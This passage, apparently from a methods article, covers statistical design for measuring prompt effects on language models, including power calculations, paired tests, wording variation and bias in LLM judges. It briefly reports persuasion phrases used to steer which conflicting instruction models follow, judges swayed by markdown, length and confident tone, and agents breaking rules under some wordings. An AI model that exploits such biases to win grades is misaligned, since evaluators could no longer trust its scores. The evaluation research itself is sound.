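The last row divides the gain by the distance from the starting score to 100%. This corrects for limited headroom, and on a factual task it also gives the share of errors that the intervention removed. But it treats rises and falls differently. A rise from 95% to 98% covers 60% of the distance to 100%, while a fall from 98% back to 95% covers only 3% of the distance to 0%, so undoing the change would look about 20 times smaller than making it.

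Percentage points are the best measure for estimating how many users will get a different answer. Log-odds are better for testing whether a prompt has an equally strong effect on different tasks. Researchers need to estimate them for each question, because an overall score can combine questions with settled answers and questions with uncertain ones. If all ten replies to a question are correct, its estimated log-odds are infinite. A logistic mixed-effects model avoids this problem by estimating all the questions together.

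Cohen's d is a common choice for ratings, but it depends on how varied the questions are. A gain of 0.3 on a five-point scale gives a d of 0.5 if scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, but only 0.25 if a more varied set of questions raises the standard deviation to 1.2. A difference in d between exam questions and essays therefore partly reflects the choice of questions.

In the table, the interaction is positive in percentage points and negative in log-odds, so two researchers with the same data could reach opposite conclusions. The same reversal occurred with real data in *The Scaling and Modeling of Pay*, where education appeared to raise pay more for men in money terms but more for women in log pay. Researchers should choose a scale before seeing the results and publish the raw rates so that others can calculate the effects on other scales. The choice matters less when an intervention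 raises one rate and lowers another, because none of these scales can reverse the direction of a change.

Measuring the same outcome on factual and open-ended tasks also helps. One candidate is the share of replies that give the model's most common answer from before the intervention. For "Who wrote Hamlet?" that answer is Shakespeare, and for the remote-work question it might be a refusal to choose. This measure puts both questions on one scale but misses changes in reasons and tone.

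### How many responses are enough?

The number of responses needed for each prompt depends on the starting rate p₁ and the new rate p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The formula assumes that all responses are independent. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 responses per condition, and a rise from 95% to 95.5% takes about 29,000. (The formula itself gives 1,562 and 28,405, and a standard correction for working with whole-number counts adds about 40 and 400.)

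Detecting an effect one tenth the size would normally require 100 times as much data, but here it requires only 18 times as much because individual results vary less near 95%.

A study can easily miss a prompt's effect on factual questions even if the effect, measured in log-odds, is as large as on open-ended ones. A shift of 0.2 in log-odds raises a rate of 50% to 55%, but a rate of 95% only to 95.9%. With 1,600 responses per condition, a study would detect the first change four times out of five, but the second only about one time in five. Detecting the second as reliably as the first would require about 9,000 responses per condition.

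Asking the same questions with and without the intervention can greatly reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty between questions then cancel out. What matters is how many questions change. With *g* questions going from wrong to right, *l* going from right to wrong and *N* in total, the formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ (g + l)/N − ((g − l)/N)² ] / ((g − l)/N)²

Suppose the rise from 50% to 55% comes from 10% of questions becoming right and 5% becoming wrong. The test then needs about 460 questions, each asked both ways. If the rise from 95% to 95.5% comes from 1% becoming right and 0.5% becoming wrong, the test needs about 4,700.

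Pairing helps less when replies vary from run to run. If a model has a 50% chance of giving a particular verdict on every question, pairing doesn't make the comparison more precise, because there are no differences between questions for it to remove. Pairing is most useful for factual answers that the model gives consistently, and uncertain answers need repeated sampling.

### Repeated replies

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much repeated sampling helps when the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Taking two replies per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and taking four reduces it by half. Taking more replies can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

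Comparing two conditions on 198 such questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, a test with one reply per question can reliably detect only effects of about 13 percentage points. Ten replies reduce this to about 7. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5, apparently because of a slip in subtracting the covariance.)

Replies to the same question tend to resemble each other, so an analysis has to treat them as a group rather than count ten replies to each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent answers. The same applies to related questions, such as several about one passage of text. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

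Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation, though it may take less compute. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions with evenly spread chances of a correct answer, this turns every slight preference into a fixed answer and triples the variance between questions. It can also change the average score. If the chances of a correct answer run evenly from 33% to 100%, the average is 67% at ordinary temperature and 75% at zero.

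Averages can also hide uneven results. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, ran GPT-5.5 nine times on each of nine prompts. On one problem, a prompt written as direct commands averaged 75 points out of 100 and one written as a lesson averaged 58, but both had a median of 65. A few unusually good or bad runs produced the 17-point gap.

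### Several wordings and a neutral control

A study of rudeness that uses one rude sentence tests only that sentence. Suppose the effects of different rude sentences have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Even with a million replies to one sentence, the estimate for rudeness in general would have a standard error of 4 points, while using 16 sentences would reduce it to about 1. Haase and colleagues describe a similar problem with taking one reply per prompt, which they compare to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, where researchers treat a sample of stimuli as though it were the whole set.

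Different wordings can have very different effects. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that it reduces it. They put one of 400 short phrases before the second instruction and recorded which instruction the model followed. The phrases covered 13 strategies, such as claiming authority or expressing distress. The ten most effective phrases led models to follow only the second instruction 74% to 85% of the time, and the ten least effective did so less than 11% of the time. Effectiveness varied widely even among phrases that used the same strategy.

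Geng and colleagues also tried meaningless Latin filler of the same length as the real phrases. Without any added text, the models usually attempted both instructions. With the filler, the Qwen models followed only the second instruction 42% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% with real phrases. One Qwen model had attempted both instructions 97% of the time without added text, so more than half of the apparent effect on that model could come from having any text in that position. However, the Qwen models sometimes copied the filler into their replies as a label, so it was not entirely neutral. An ordinary but uninformative sentence, such as "This message was typed on a computer", would probably be a better control.

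Testing several wordings also reveals changes that an average hides. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with paraphrases checked for equivalent meaning. Average accuracy typically changed by 0% to 5%, yet on up to 23% of questions, the answer to the original wording received a different mark from the most common mark across the paraphrases. Factual answers could also be marked "not attempted", so not every mismatch was a change between right and wrong. On one factual test, GPT-3.5 had a mismatch rate of 21.8%, but it got only 9.1% of the questions right with the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote across the paraphrases, so at most 15.9% of the questions can have changed between correct and not correct.

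### Graders that reward style

An LLM judge can be sensitive to wording as well. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges the same question in opposite forms, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge should say yes to one and no to the other. The other tasks were to judge whether an answer was true, whether a reply gave real help with a prohibited goal (a jailbreak), and whether a sentence was grammatical. All 14 judges sometimes contradicted themselves. The figures for five of them are the percentages of pairs with contradictory answers.

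| Judge | Truth | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 |

A judge that answered at random would contradict itself half the time, so a rate of 84.7% means that the smallest model usually gave the same yes-or-no answer to both questions. Some of the better judges' contradictions may be ordinary variation between runs. Llama models tended to say yes and OpenAI models tended to say no, so the form of the question could change a measured refusal rate even if the prompt under study stayed the same.

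If the judge's question stays the same, errors of this kind affect both conditions and usually make a real effect look smaller. Errors that depend on the style of the reply are worse, because a persona or a change of tone alters style. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (a simple code for headings, bold text and bullet points). The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. If a tie counts as half a win, 0.76 is a win rate of 88%. A persona that only made a model use more headings could therefore look like a large improvement. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, so easier reading probably explains only a little of the judges' preference.

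Answer length can also bias a judge. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although longer summaries may sometimes have been better. Soumik tested padded answers and found that Llama 3.3 70B favored the longer version (a score of 0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter one (−0.12). A persona that makes answers wordier could therefore seem to help under one judge but not another.

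Tone can have the same effect. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges favour an authoritative tone even when it has nothing to do with correctness. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to advice questions are good, with or without an assertive persona. The judge passes all the good answers, plus 10% of the bad ones when they sound hesitant and 20% when they sound confident. By making the answers sound confident instead of hesitant, the persona raises the pass rate from 64% to 68% without improving the advice. On factual questions, the judge can compare each answer with a reference, so tone should matter much less. The judge's bias would then make the persona appear to improve advice more than factual answers, even if it changed only the tone of both.

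Researchers can estimate this bias by rewriting some of the original answers in the new tone, without changing their content, and measuring how much the scores rise. They should also have people grade a sample from each condition without knowing which prompt produced it. Soumik's best method reversed the order of the answers and made the judge reason through a list of criteria, but the judge's verdicts matched human labels only 71% of the time.

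### A workable design

A study that wanted to separate the effect of the task from the effect of uncertainty could proceed as follows.

1. **Sort the tasks by uncertainty.** Choose 200 factual and 200 open-ended questions, including obscure facts and opinions that the model rarely varies. Sample 20 replies to each at the model's usual temperature, and group the questions by how often the most common answer appears. Each group should contain both kinds of question, so that researchers can compare facts and opinions on which the model is equally unsure. They should then discard these replies and measure the effect on new ones. A question that looked uncertain partly by luck will tend to look more settled next time, whatever the prompt.

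2. **Vary the wording and match the control.** Write 20 versions of the intervention and 20 neutral texts of the same lengths, and have people check that none adds information or instructions. One reply to each question with each text makes 16,000 replies. Suppose the factual answers start near 95% and the open-ended ones near 50%, and the effects have a standard deviation of 10 points between questions and 4 between wordings. This design should then reliably detect an interaction of about 6 points. Comparisons within one uncertainty group would be less precise.

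3. **Measure several properties of each answer.** These should include the main answer or verdict, correctness where there is a reference, hedging, length and refusals. A program that extracts answers should accept different phrasings, since rigid extraction can create false sensitivity. Because some property will probably change by chance, researchers should choose the main outcome and its scale in advance and correct for the other tests. A study of 162 useless personas would find about eight "significant" effects at the 5% level without such a correction.

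4. **Report the average and the worst wording for safety.** If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs with 19 wordings and in 60% with one other, the average is 4.9%, which gives no hint of the dangerous wording. The worst result needs a second test with new replies, because picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates it. Among 30 wordings with a true rate of 5% and 100 replies each, the worst would show about 10% on average. Researchers should also report the share of scenarios in which the agent behaves safely under every wording, since different wordings may cause failures in different scenarios.
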